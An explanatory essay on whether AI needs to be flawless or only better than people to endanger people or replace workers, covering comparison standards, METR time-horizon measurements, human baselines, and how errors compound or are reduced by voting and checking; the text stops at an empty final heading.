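# Must AI Be Perfect, or Only Better Than Humans, to Endanger People or Replace Workers?

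## What does it mean to say that AI need only be better than people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computers for work that ordinarily calls for human judgement, such as driving a car, reading an X-ray or replying to a complaint. Both AI systems and people make mistakes at this work. Those who say that AI need only be better than people mean that an AI system could endanger people or replace workers once it makes fewer mistakes than people do, or costs less. This is the usual reply to the argument that AI systems make too many mistakes to do great harm, or for a sensible employer to give them many jobs.

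Both sides are easy to find in print. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University argued in the university's *AI is Not a High-Precision Technology* (2024) that AI works by probability and approximation, that its errors can threaten lives in fields such as medicine, and that it should therefore complement workers, not displace them. The Oman Observer column *Don't get misled about AI, stop freaking out* (2026) says the possibility that AI will take all our jobs "has been hyped by industry leaders". Isaac Ben-Israel takes the other side in The Jerusalem Post's *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence* (November 2026), noting that cars still kill people after a century of safety engineering. He writes of a guarantee against all harm that "we have never achieved it with human intelligence".

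These writers are addressing somewhat different questions. Marwala counts errors as a hazard, which is nearly the opposite of treating them as a safeguard. Ben-Israel asks what a regulator should permit, which has little to do with what an employer would pay for. Much of the disagreement comes from treating such questions as one.

### Agents, hallucinations, benchmarks and error rates

Many of today's AI systems are language models, which are programs that learn patterns from a very large body of text and use them to produce new text. A chatbot is a language model that holds a conversation. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system, without a person directing each step. If a customer wants to return a coat, a chatbot can explain the policy, while an agent can look up the order, book the courier and issue the refund. IT-Online's *If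 GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner in early 2026, in which 58% of those who use generative AI had used it to complete a task on their behalf. The difference matters when judging mistakes because a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody relies on it, whereas an agent's mistake, such as a wrong refund, can take effect before anyone notices it.

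A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as fluently and confidently as a true one. Business Standard's *The flaw in being flawless* notes that some researchers prefer the word "confabulation", because the model fills a gap with something plausible without necessarily detecting the gap. People often notice their own mistakes and go back to correct them. *AI's most dangerous answers are the ones that are 95% right* (Berry, 2026) adds that an almost-right answer is the hardest kind to catch. If so, a more accurate system may make mistakes that are fewer but harder to spot.

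Developers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The error rate is the share of attempts that fail, so a system that gives 60 wrong answers to 1,000 questions has an error rate of 6%. All mistakes count equally in this rate, so a wrong opening time counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. The rate on a benchmark may also differ from the rate on customers' questions, because the benchmark covers only a particular set of questions.

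### Older versions of the argument

The British mathematician Alan Turing discussed a version of the objection in February 1947, before anyone had a working electronic computer that stored its own program. He was lecturing on the machine he was designing, the Automatic Computing Engine, and the lecture now appears in *The Essential Turing* (2004). This version came from mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into the provable and the unprovable, so any machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. A human mathematician, the argument went, would search for new methods and ought to reach a decision eventually.

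Turing answered that a machine could be allowed to give occasional wrong answers instead of sometimes giving no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, but their colleagues overlook it and give them another chance, whereas the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorems constrain only a machine that must never be wrong, so they put no limit on how well a machine can do if it is allowed some mistakes.

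Turing accepted mistakes from a machine that was exploring, but he wanted proof of its accuracy when people would rely on its figures. Earlier in the same lecture, he discussed long numerical calculations, which human clerks then did by hand. A clerk could use common sense to judge how accurate an answer was, but a digital computer could not, so Turing wanted mathematicians to prove how large the error could be. He also expected the machine to take over the work of the people who ran it, including the skilled "masters" who wrote its instructions, and he suspected that they would defend their jobs with "well chosen gibberish". He therefore thought a machine could make mistakes and still replace experts.

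In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz complained that writers on public policy kept comparing an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal, when the real choice was between imperfect arrangements. He called this the "nirvana approach", and later writers call it the nirvana fallacy. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) reproduces the passage in which he lists the errors it leads to: the grass is always greener (whatever replaces a flawed arrangement will be better), the free lunch (the improvement will cost nothing) and "people could be different" (the plan works if human nature changes).

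Someone who rejects an AI system merely because it makes mistakes is taking the nirvana approach, which means comparing something real with something ideal. Enthusiasts can do this as easily as sceptics. A manager does it by listing the failings of tired and distracted staff, then imagining a replacement that has no failings and needs no supervision.

Before Demsetz made his argument, the American psychologist Paul Meehl had already collected data on two ways of making a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient will recover. He compared them in a 1954 book. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* defines the two methods. In the clinical method, an expert thinks over the facts informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure turns the facts into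 a prediction, for example an equation that weights each fact and adds up the results. Such an equation involves no understanding of the patient, and its predictions are often wrong.

Statistical methods still do well. Meehl found that they matched or beat the experts in all but 1 of 20 studies, as Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006) recount. By the time Grove and Meehl wrote, there were 136 studies, and the mechanical method almost always did as well or better. Meehl later wrote that the clinician came out ahead in no more than 5% of them, as quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

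That 5% can mislead, because "equal or superior" includes many ties and the average advantage is modest. Aegisdottir's team pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) and found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for the statistical methods. Formulas do less well still in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded, from a limited number of studies, that such rules are rarely superior to doctors' judgement. No rule both missed fewer cases of disease and cleared more healthy people than doctors did. A rule that does better on one count tends to do worse on the other, so whether it is better overall depends on how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm.

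Still, Meehl's research shows that a crude and fallible procedure can match or outperform trained professionals at part of their work, so AI's mistakes alone cannot show that it is worse than the people who do the job now.

### Five standards

The phrase "better than people" doesn't specify which people, or whether "better" takes price into account. Writers use at least five standards and often switch between them without saying so.

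The strictest standard is that the system be flawless. Mark McNeilly, a business school professor, thinks people expect this out of habit, because with calculators and ordinary software a wrong answer meant a bug that could be found and fixed (McNeilly, in *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*). He also describes a conference panelist who dismissed worries about students handing in AI-written essays by saying that AI would never write like Shakespeare. The panelist was applying a different standard, that AI be better than the best expert, which is just as irrelevant to a professor who has to grade undergraduates.

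Jakob Nielsen, a software usability specialist, proposes comparing AI with the average worker instead. His *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human* describes a test in which judges score the AI's output on the same scale as the output of people who typically do the task. The AI passes if it beats the human average. McNeilly prefers the "Best Available Human Option", meaning the person one could get given the time, money and expertise at hand. Nielsen treats the two standards as much the same, since the available human will on average be an average human. That holds across many cases, but in a teaching hospital the available person may be a leading specialist, and in a remote village, as Nielsen says, there may be nobody.

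The same measurements can lead to opposite verdicts, depending on which people AI is compared with. Grawitch (2026), in *AI Performs Good Enough*, discusses a 2025 study by Takita and colleagues in which AI did considerably worse at diagnosis than expert physicians and about as well as physicians still in training. Whether that counts as failure depends on who would otherwise see the patient.

The loosest standard lets AI be worse than people if it is cheaper. Schneier, in *Where AI Provides Value*, lists four dimensions on which AI can outdo people. Accuracy is not one of them, although he insists that it still matters. A buyer who cares enough about those four dimensions may accept more mistakes. Bove (2026), in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, reports that most of the time the AI's work was just "minimally sufficient". The loosest standard may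 be the one that matters here, because an employer who needs only sufficient work might be content with a result that would disappoint anyone hoping for an expert.

In an example with invented figures, a retailer's customers write in to ask about refunds. The AI system gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and costs $0.50 per question, while an ordinary employee gets 8 wrong and costs $5.

| Standard | Comparison | Wrong answers per 100 | Verdict on the AI (10 wrong) |
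|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | An ideal | 0 | Fails |
| Better than the best expert | The senior refunds specialist | 2 | Fails |
| Better than the average worker | An ordinary member of staff | 8 | Fails narrowly |
| Better than whoever is available | A temporary hire in the holiday rush | 15 | Passes |
| Worse but cheaper | An ordinary member of staff, with costs counted | 8 | Passes if a mistake costs under $225 |

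Over 100 questions, the AI saves the retailer $450 and makes two extra mistakes, so the retailer gains as long as each extra mistake costs it less than $225. If the AI wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the customer bears the loss and the retailer doesn't count it.

Real retailers can also divide questions between AI and staff. In the Gartner survey, 50% of customers said that generative AI makes dealing with companies easier, but 87% said it is essential that companies also offer a way to reach a person. Gartner's Eric Keller advises companies to let the AI try to resolve an issue only when its confidence is high, and to keep a clear way to reach human staff. The AI then answers only a selected set of questions, so its error rate cannot be fairly compared with that of staff who handle everything else.

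Customers also don't know how often AI or human representatives are wrong. ConsumerAffairs' *Could AI help you in your encounters with customer service?* reports a survey of 1,000 US consumers by Capacity, a company that sells customer service automation. About 44% had come across AI information that contradicted a company's representative or policy, but the survey could not show which side was right. When the AI and the representative conflicted, 14% would trust the AI outright and 14% would trust the representative.

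### Three claims that need different evidence

Even once a standard is set, the purpose of the comparison matters. People use "better than humans" to argue that a system is safe enough to use, capable enough to do harm, or good enough to replace a worker.

Outperforming people is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI system to be safe, although it is often good evidence of safety. A system that makes more errors than a professional may still be safe to use if a professional checks its output, or if it serves people who would otherwise get no help. Some activities, however, require far greater reliability than an unaided person can provide. McNeilly criticizes perfectionism but makes exceptions for air safety, nuclear power and criminal sentencing, where he wants layers of checks. A system that makes fewer errors may also make more serious ones, or its errors may harm different people,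 which is part of the dispute over self-driving cars. Judging safety therefore requires evidence of how often and how severely a system fails in actual use, with whatever checks will be in place.

An AI system can do harm by failing at something useful, as when it misreads a scan, or by succeeding at something harmful, as when a swindler uses it to write fraudulent letters. Mistakes could protect people only in the second case, by making the harmful attempt fail, and even then the system need not be better than people to do harm. A swindler who sends ten thousand letters may need only a handful of replies, so the letters can be clumsier than a practised con artist's. Being better than people is also not enough to make a system dangerous, since a chess program can beat every human player without endangering anyone. To judge the danger, one would want to know how many attempts the user gets,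 how often an attempt works, what the user loses when an attempt fails, and what the system has access to. An average score against human experts does not provide this information.

Comparing AI with people seems most natural when the question is whether it can replace workers, but AI need not outperform workers to replace them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase that Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026) quotes with some scepticism. In the refund example, though, an employer gains from a system that does worse than its staff. Economists use the term "so-so automation" for technology just good enough to replace workers without raising productivity much.

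It is also not sufficient, because a job usually contains more than the task the AI was tested on. *Overconfident AI* mentions a Super Bowl advertisement in which Genspark invited workers to take Monday off and let its software do their jobs, and asks why any employer would want them back on Tuesday. One answer is that the software may do much of Monday's work and still leave things that only the employee can settle. Meehl's formulas had the same limitation. An equation may predict better than the psychologist, but somebody still has to interview the patient and decide what to do with the prediction.

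## Better than which people, and measured how?

Anyone who says an AI is better than people needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same task. The score the AI has to beat depends on whether those people are students or specialists, whether they have a search engine, and whether their pay depends on getting the answer right.

### Choosing the people

Researchers compare AI with very different groups of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which is about AI with the full range of human mental abilities, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. An AI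 could easily beat the first group at programming, which most adults have never learned, and still be far behind the second.

The human baseline also depends on how researchers reduce the results to one number. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes a test of how well people and AI systems learn the rules of small simulated worlds. The researchers recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. Scores varied widely, often because some participants weren't trying very hard, so the researchers used the 80th-percentile score on each problem as human performance. An AI that matches it has done better than roughly four in five of the human attempts. This choice is defensible for measuring what attentive people can do, but no participant produced the overall score, since each attempted only five problems.

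The human baseline also depends on which tools people can use. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let people use language models on some of its machine learning tasks, whereas the WeirdML benchmark assumes a median AI researcher who works without them. People with AI help finish sooner, so the same task counts as shorter and an AI that completes it looks less impressive. The WeirdML times are also a language model's estimates of how long the work would take, rather than measurements of real researchers.

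Familiarity with the job may matter most. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

AI developers don't always publish enough for a reader to tell which comparison they made. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers should state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. Many of the recommended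 details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. The sample is small, and the check covered the whole evaluation, not just the human baseline.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to express what AI can do in human terms. It measures tasks by how long they take people, and gives the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. Converting data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that simulates financial trades took eight hours.

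METR paid people to attempt most of these tasks and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. The researchers then ran each AI about eight times on every task and recorded whether it succeeded. The AI's own speed doesn't affect its horizon, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time.

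METR then fits a curve for each AI that relates its chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

logit p = a − b log₂ t

where the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). With t in minutes, a is the logit for a one-minute task, and b is the amount by which the logit falls each time the task doubles in length. (A rival model, with a constant chance of failure per minute of work, gives a differently shaped curve.) At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1 to 1 and the logit is 0, so the 50% horizon is

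log₂ t = a/b

At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the logit is about 1.39, so log₂ t = (a − 1.39)/b at the 80% horizon. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR first estimated a = 4.1 and b = 0.58. With those values, log₂ t at the 50% horizon is a/b, or about 7.1, which makes that horizon roughly 2.3 hours.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a blog post from early 2026, fits the same curve to the people METR hired. Most of the following table comes from the post's figures and the comments below it, and the rest comes from putting the fitted values into the formula. Claude Opus 4.5 is a model that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025.

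| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's human testers | 98 minutes | about 8 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | about 26 minutes | about 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | about 27 minutes | about 33% |

Opus 4.5 has twice the horizon of GPT-5 at a 50% success rate and practically the same horizon at 80%. Its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, but it is no more reliable on short ones. Whether it was a big advance therefore depends on the success rate required.

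### Where the AI's curve crosses the human one

Neither 50% nor 80% has any connection with how often people succeed. The post therefore proposes a different measure, the task length up to which the AI is more reliable than the human testers. Write a_h and b_h for the human values. The two curves cross where a − b log₂ t = a_h − b_h log₂ t, which rearranges to

log₂ t = (a − a_h)/(b − b_h)

The human values are a_h = 2.55 and b_h = 0.39. For GPT-5 the formula gives 1.55/0.19, or about 8.2, and with unrounded figures the two curves cross at 269 minutes. So although GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2.3 hours, it was more reliable than METR's testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. The testers did better on longer tasks because their chance of success fell more slowly with task length.

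This measure can become very large as the two slopes converge, because their difference is in the denominator. Suppose an AI's intercept, a, stays 1.5 above the human one. If the slopes differ by 0.2, the curves cross at 2 to the power 7.5 minutes, or about three hours. If they differ by 0.1, the curves cross at 2 to the power 15 minutes, or about 23 days. At 0.05, they cross at 2 to the power 30 minutes, or about 2,000 years. Each halving of the difference squares the number of minutes. If the slopes are equal, the curves never cross and the AI is ahead at every length.

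Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, almost the same as the testers', and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. METR has played down its human success rates because the testers had little incentive to finish long tasks, so the post also uses a hypothetical baseline in which better-motivated people succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Against that baseline, Opus 4.5's horizon is 35.9 minutes.

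Both calculations use the same AI, which succeeds on about a third of 16-hour tasks according to its fitted curve. That is 11 percentage points better than the people METR tested and 17 points worse than the hypothetical ones. An employer would care about this difference, but it is much less extreme than the difference between half an hour and 845,000 years. Comparing success rates at a few given task lengths is more informative than looking for the crossing point.

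The post's author doesn't take the 444 billion literally either. When the slopes are that close, a tiny error in either one changes the answer enormously, and at such lengths both the AI and the people would almost always fail. The calculation also extends the human curve far beyond any task that METR gave people. The author's main conclusion is more modest, namely that METR's horizons at a fixed success rate are a poor guide to how near AI is to human level. On the human curve, people would succeed at only about 3% of tasks that take a month, so it seems odd to demand 50% from an AI before calling it human-level. (That 3% fits a month of 720 hours. For a working month of 167 hours, the curve gives about 7%.)

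The post also projects when AI will be more reliable than people at every task length. The projected date is September 2026 if the baseline is METR's actual testers, late December 2026 if people succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 if they succeed on 80%. A stronger human baseline delays the date by months, even though it shrinks the horizon about ten-billionfold. These dates rest on a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The post acknowledges that the statistical case for the hyperbola depends on which models are included. Extending the trend in the slopes alone gives about 2029.

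One commenter objected that the slopes show no consistent trend to extend. The ratio between an AI's 50% and 80% horizons, which depends only on the slope, goes up and down from one OpenAI model to the next. The commenter also suspected that Opus 4.5's curve is flat because it did surprisingly badly on some short tasks, in which case its enormous horizon would partly reflect a weakness. The author replied that the trend among OpenAI's models is statistically significant, but agreed that it is noisy and that the trend across companies became significant only when Opus 4.5 was included. The author also conceded that Opus 4.5 is somewhat less reliable than the GPT-5 models on short tasks.

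Nguyen and Fithian's results give further reason for doubt. They compared METR's usual method, which fits a separate slope to each AI, with one that gives every AI the same slope. The shared slope was better at predicting success on new tasks according to 11 of their 12 measures. If differences in slope between AI systems are mostly noise, a measure that depends on one AI's slope catching up with the human one mostly measures noise. This doesn't undermine the basic idea of comparing AI with people at each task length.

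METR has also compared AI with people by cost. Its "expenditure horizon," described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of their time for each 1% gain in speed. Most of that time went into ideas that failed, so the figure includes the cost of human error. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The human cost is very uncertain, since METR based it on interviews with two of the most active contributors and on an AI's estimate.

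### The newest estimates and the limits of the tasks

The longest 50% horizon METR has measured has more than quadrupled since GPT-5. In a revision with 228 tasks, METR raised its estimates to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. It estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May. Horizons at 80% have grown at about the same rate but are much shorter. For the models in the original study, they were a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons.

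METR has run out of hard tasks, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set. Even for Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote of such results that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

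The human data are also weakest for long tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. Nguyen and Fithian report that, across the whole set, a task typically had about four human attempts, and 29% of the task lengths are an expert's estimate. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the human sample "exceedingly small" and biased, and says that METR has been less open about this than about its unrealistic tasks. Two of the biases work in opposite directions. METR counts only the times of people who succeeded, who were probably faster than the people who gave up. But its testers were new to each task, so they were slower than someone who does that work every day.

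Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look like a tenfold gain on METR's chart.

The idea of a time horizon may stop making sense for very long tasks. A METR employee observes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that few jobs are intrinsically a year long. Most big software projects consist of many shorter jobs that a team can divide among its members. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, and other agents could divide the work and keep good records, they might make steady progress on projects of almost any size. The writer doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a project that cleanly is itself a long and difficult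 task.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR widened the set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

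One company's internal figures look much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work, which is messier than a benchmark.

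He is probably right about the messiness, but part of the gap may come from whose time was measured. OpenAI's figures are presumably based on how long its own researchers take, and they know the company's code, while METR's are based on how long outsiders take. If outsiders take 5 to 18 times as long, as they did with METR's software, a three-hour job at OpenAI would take 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale. A success rate near one half would then be about what METR's estimates predict. That ratio comes from a small set of issues at one organization, so it can only show that the two sets of figures need not conflict.

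### Is 50% good enough?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% threshold. When METR's May estimate caused alarm online, he argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that generative AI's main weakness is reliability, which a chart based on only 50% success doesn't measure. People had said that Mythos "broke" the chart by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus replied that this was true only at 50%, and that the same tasks would still be hard for Mythos if METR required 80% or 95% success. He also noted that the chart covers only software, and he expected Mythos to complete few of the online jobs in a broader benchmark, the Remote Labor Index.

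People fail long tasks too. In the original study, the professionals METR hired as testers succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks. They also failed 13 of 249 attempts at tasks that take half a minute or less. A standard that rules out an AI for a job because it fails half the time would also rule out these professionals.

This reply works against anyone who treats a 50% score as a failing peculiar to machines, but it doesn't show that AI is dependable. On the fitted curve, the testers' own 80% horizon is about 8 minutes, meaning that they fail about one in five tasks of that length. Hardly any employer would keep an engineer with that record. Real staff do better because they know the system, can ask a colleague what a request means and can come back to it the next day. METR's testers are therefore more like a contractor who has just arrived than the employee whom an AI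 would replace.

A 50% success rate can also combine tasks the AI always completes with tasks it always fails. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. When an AI attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, against about 60% if each attempt had been independent. An employer who can tell beforehand which tasks the AI handles well can therefore divide the work, as retailers can with customers' questions, rather than accept an AI that fails half the time.

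Marcus's point holds up well on the hardest tasks. According to Planned Obsolescence, METR had 19 software engineering tasks it expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, but only 4 reliably.

The data he asks for, at 95% or 99% success, would be hard to collect. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could spoil the result. If 1 task in 100 has a broken scoring program, even a perfect worker scores only 99%. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the other two, since those have grown in step, but it could still be far shorter. On the early estimate for GPT-5, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. It also gives the human testers a 99% horizon of less than two seconds, so the curve is probably not much use at 99% for either GPT-5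 or the testers.

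## How do errors add up, and when can repetition remove them?

An AI's chance of achieving an aim depends on its error rate on a single attempt, how many attempts or steps the aim takes, and how many of them have to succeed. Every payment in a payroll must be correct for the payroll to be correct, but a mathematician needs only one valid proof to prove a theorem.

### Every-time tasks and one-success tasks

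In an every-time task, every attempt or step must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is p^n. An AI that gets 99% of steps right will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 90% of the time.

In a one-success task, a single success among many attempts is enough. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

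1 − (1 − p)^n

An AI that fails 19 times out of 20 therefore has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The formula holds only if a failed attempt doesn't spoil the next one. A success is also useful only if someone can recognise it. A computer can check a formal proof, so a mathematician can discard 49 bad ones with little effort. But if an AI draws up 50 investment plans and two or three are sound, they are not much use to an investor who can't tell which ones they are.

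AI researchers measure both quantities. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an AI succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 97% and its pass^5 is 3%. Real attempts are less independent than this. GPT-5, for instance, always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and never solved another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, its pass@5 across all these tasks is 66% and its pass^5 is 34%. An AI that tends to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time does better than independent attempts would when every attempt must succeed, and worse when one success is enough.

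Steps within a task aren't independent either. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined agents' runs of 20 to 200 steps and found that one wrong step makes the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. This makes recovery much harder in tasks that allow it, but it doesn't change p^n if the first mistake already ruins the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks of increasing length, and success fell most steeply where one bad early edit invalidated everything after it. A good score at the usual test length was almost no help in predicting how an agent would do twenty steps later.

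### Does an AI fail at a constant rate?

Many employers would care more about an AI's 99% horizon than about its 50% horizon. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one to the other. He supposed that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon, T50, is the half-life:

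chance of success = 0.5^(t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An AI with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The length of task that it completes with probability q is

T50 × ln q / ln 0.5

which makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

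Ord drew these curves over METR's data for six AI systems and judged that they fitted roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he made no formal statistical comparison. METR's human testers did better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, but Ord also pointed out that averaging strong and weak testers would produce the same pattern.

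The model is too optimistic about short tasks. The 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured were a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizons, not a third. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate after a reanalysis of METR's data with a second adjustable number, k:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, close to what METR measured, but the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon. The AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 37 seconds, instead of the 10 minutes that a constant failure rate would give. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits slightly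 better than this one and gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long. He concludes that the 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

Even the falling failure rate may be an illusion. Suppose the AI's failure rate stays constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 10 hours. The average success rate is then 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks, so the AI seems to hardly ever fail in the second hour. This is because it has already failed almost all the harder tasks by the end of the first hour.

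Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, and uses repeated runs to look for one. Zhao compares the chance that two runs of a task both succeed with the chance that one run of a longer task succeeds, and finds the length at which the two chances match. The matching task should be twice as long if the failure rate is constant, longer than that if the rate falls during a task, and shorter if it rises. For the five leading models in METR's original data, it was less than twice as long, which is evidence against a falling rate. In the newer data, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people. The method also relies on assumptions that the data cannot test, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones.

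An AI may also fail at a long task because the task is harder, rather than because it has more steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length like a chess player's rating, with longer tasks as stronger opponents, and explains the data about as well as Ord's first model. If AI fails at long tasks through occasional slips, dividing the tasks up and catching the slips can make it more reliable, but that won't help much if some part of the task is beyond the AI altogether.

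### Voting, checking and retrying

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by running several copies of each component and passing on the majority's output. The parts that pick the majority can fail too, so the method works only if the components are reliable enough to begin with.

The same can be done with an AI's answers. If three independent answers are each right 90% of the time, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The gain is much larger over a long every-time task:

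| Votes per step | Majority right on one step | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 42% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 76% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 91% |

Voting between two possible answers lowers accuracy if each vote is usually wrong. If each vote is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

Checking answers takes fewer attempts than voting on them if a good check exists. Each step then needs only one correct attempt, even in a task where every step must succeed. Suppose an AI gets a step right 90% of the time and can try it up to three times, and a perfect check rejects every wrong answer. Its chance of getting the step right is 99.9%, the same as with nine votes, but it needs only 1.11 attempts per step on average.

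The check has to be very good, though. If it lets through one wrong answer in ten and the AI keeps trying until an answer passes, each step is right 98.9% of the time, which gives only a 33% chance of completing 100 steps. The AI also can't retry after doing something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

Asking a model to check its own work may not be enough. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes a comparison of three models in which the weakest corrected 26.8% of its errors unaided and the strongest corrected only 16.7%. The strongest made far fewer errors, so the ones it did make may have been harder to spot. These were older models, but the survey found that checks worked better when they didn't rely on a single model's unaided judgement.

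### A million steps without an error

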